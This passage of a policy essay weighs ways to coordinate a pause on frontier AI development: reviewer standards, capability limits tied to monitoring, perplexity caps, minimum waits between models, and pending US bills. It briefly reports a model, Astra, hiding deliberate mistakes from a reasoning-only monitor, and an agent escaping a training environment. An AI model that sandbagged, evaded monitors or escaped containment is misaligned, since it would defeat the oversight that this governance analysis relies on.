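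The main weakness of this approach is that an AI developer has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet, using tests that the model may recognise. An aircraft maker can test parts until they break and draw on decades of accidents. A strict reviewer could reject every case and start a hold tomorrow, while a lenient one might never start it. The reviewer's standard would therefore be the real trigger, and developers would have to agree in advance on that standard and who applies it.

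Repeated reviews also create more chances for mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of unsafe training runs, the chance of approving at least one of ten unsafe runs is about 40%. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the decision to a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or refuse new training. The board would be more independent than a company's own safety committee, but it would still need a written standard.

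### OpenAI's shared limits

At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes *relative to people*. The limits would apply to all the leading developers, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

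Under one interpretation, developers have already passed that first limit, because Astra could hide most of its deliberate mistakes from a monitor that read only its written reasoning. Monitors that also see a model's actions do better, so developers would have to agree on which kind of monitoring counts and how often it may fail.

The comparison with people is also unclear. If human ability includes what people can do with AI tools, each better model could raise the limit for the next one.

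To compare models, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that later training mainly harnesses it. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. The score is based on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

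log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and a lower score is better. The left-hand column of scores comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The percentages assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
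|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Perplexity has two advantages over the other measures. Developers can follow it during training, so they could stop a run before finishing the model. Unlike a compute cap, it also reflects improvements in algorithms, at least those that improve text prediction. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural measure to track and set limits on.

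But small differences in the score can correspond to large differences in ability, and nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score. Developers also split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their scores (loss per token) are 1.00 and 1.11. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the developers would also need a common set of texts that none of them had trained on.

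The more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite being released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best score had risen from 126 to at least 150 by then. A perplexity cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed almost all of that progress.

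Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a cap would at most halve the pace, from 14 points a year to 7. At 7 points a year, models would still gain 35 points in five years, almost as much as they did between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Ivanov isn't sure that the result would carry over, especially if developers moved all their effort into later training, which could make the cap even less effective.

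Perplexity would be more useful as a warning sign than as the only limit, because a developer could stay within a perplexity cap and still build a much more dangerous model.

### A minimum wait between models

Anthropic has proposed limiting how soon a new model may help build the next one. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models' abilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company also says it is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Citing Reuters, Parekh adds that Dario Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

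The unusual strength of this rule is that it sets a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. The limit applies without anyone having to prove that an intelligence explosion has begun. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. On his assumption that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude after it takes off, the waits would add only 84 days. The longer waits that Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months.

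A 90-day wait ends whether or not researchers have found the model safe. The previous model can also continue the research in the meantime, and it may be almost as good. A wait is useful because it slows development and would give outside assessors time to work, but the agreement would still need a rule for what happens if they find something alarming shortly before the wait ends.

### Whom would the rules bind?

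Anthropic's promises to delay, as rewritten in February 2026, apply only if it is clearly ahead or if its protections are worse than those of all its competitors. Neither promise covers a close race in which no company can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, which is the situation a hold is meant to prevent.

A coordinated pause would close this gap. Each developer would promise to stop when the trigger appeared anywhere, provided the others also stopped and let outsiders check. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. Constantin quotes its complaint that this came "at a real competitive cost". Under a coordinated pause, its rivals would have paused too.

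Company leaders say they want shared rules. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says developers should agree on when to slow or stop, and should put safety first if they can't meet the standard without slowing down. Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* reports that Jakub Pachocki wants voluntary promises to become mandatory and suggests that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that making developers publish their safety practices is no longer enough.

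AI companies may not be able to arrange a pause on their own. Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

So far the US government has offered less than that. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits, and backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a deal in which the companies press ahead and police themselves.

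Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, though none is law yet:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and put its evaluators inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
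| FRONTIER Act | Set up a regulator that could block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a hold. If any one of its listed traits makes a system illegal, the trait that is easiest to reach sets the stopping point. The magazine Reason objects that the bill would criminalise today's AI. People who want to stop now may see that as an advantage, but it would be a serious mistake in a law meant to leave existing models in use.

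The MONITOR Act applies at release, which is too late for a model that could escape or speed up research inside the company. The SAFE AI Act fits the danger from automated research better because it could limit the pace of AI development. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. At the current rate, models would gain 21 points on Epoch AI's index in that time, about the same as the gain from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

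A law could also bind too few developers. Lehane wants federal safety rules to cover only the handful of well-funded companies at the frontier, and warns against turning those rules into a policy on open-weight models. That spares small developers rules they don't need, but the makers of open-weight models would reach the frontier about four months into a hold if they kept their present pace. The law should therefore apply to any developer that reaches the level where the leaders stopped, including those that were far below it when the law passed.

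American law can't bind Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, so the hold would also need an agreement with China. Congress could still let the government order a pause as soon as a bill passes, and leave the detailed speed limits until the new regulator has the staff to enforce them.
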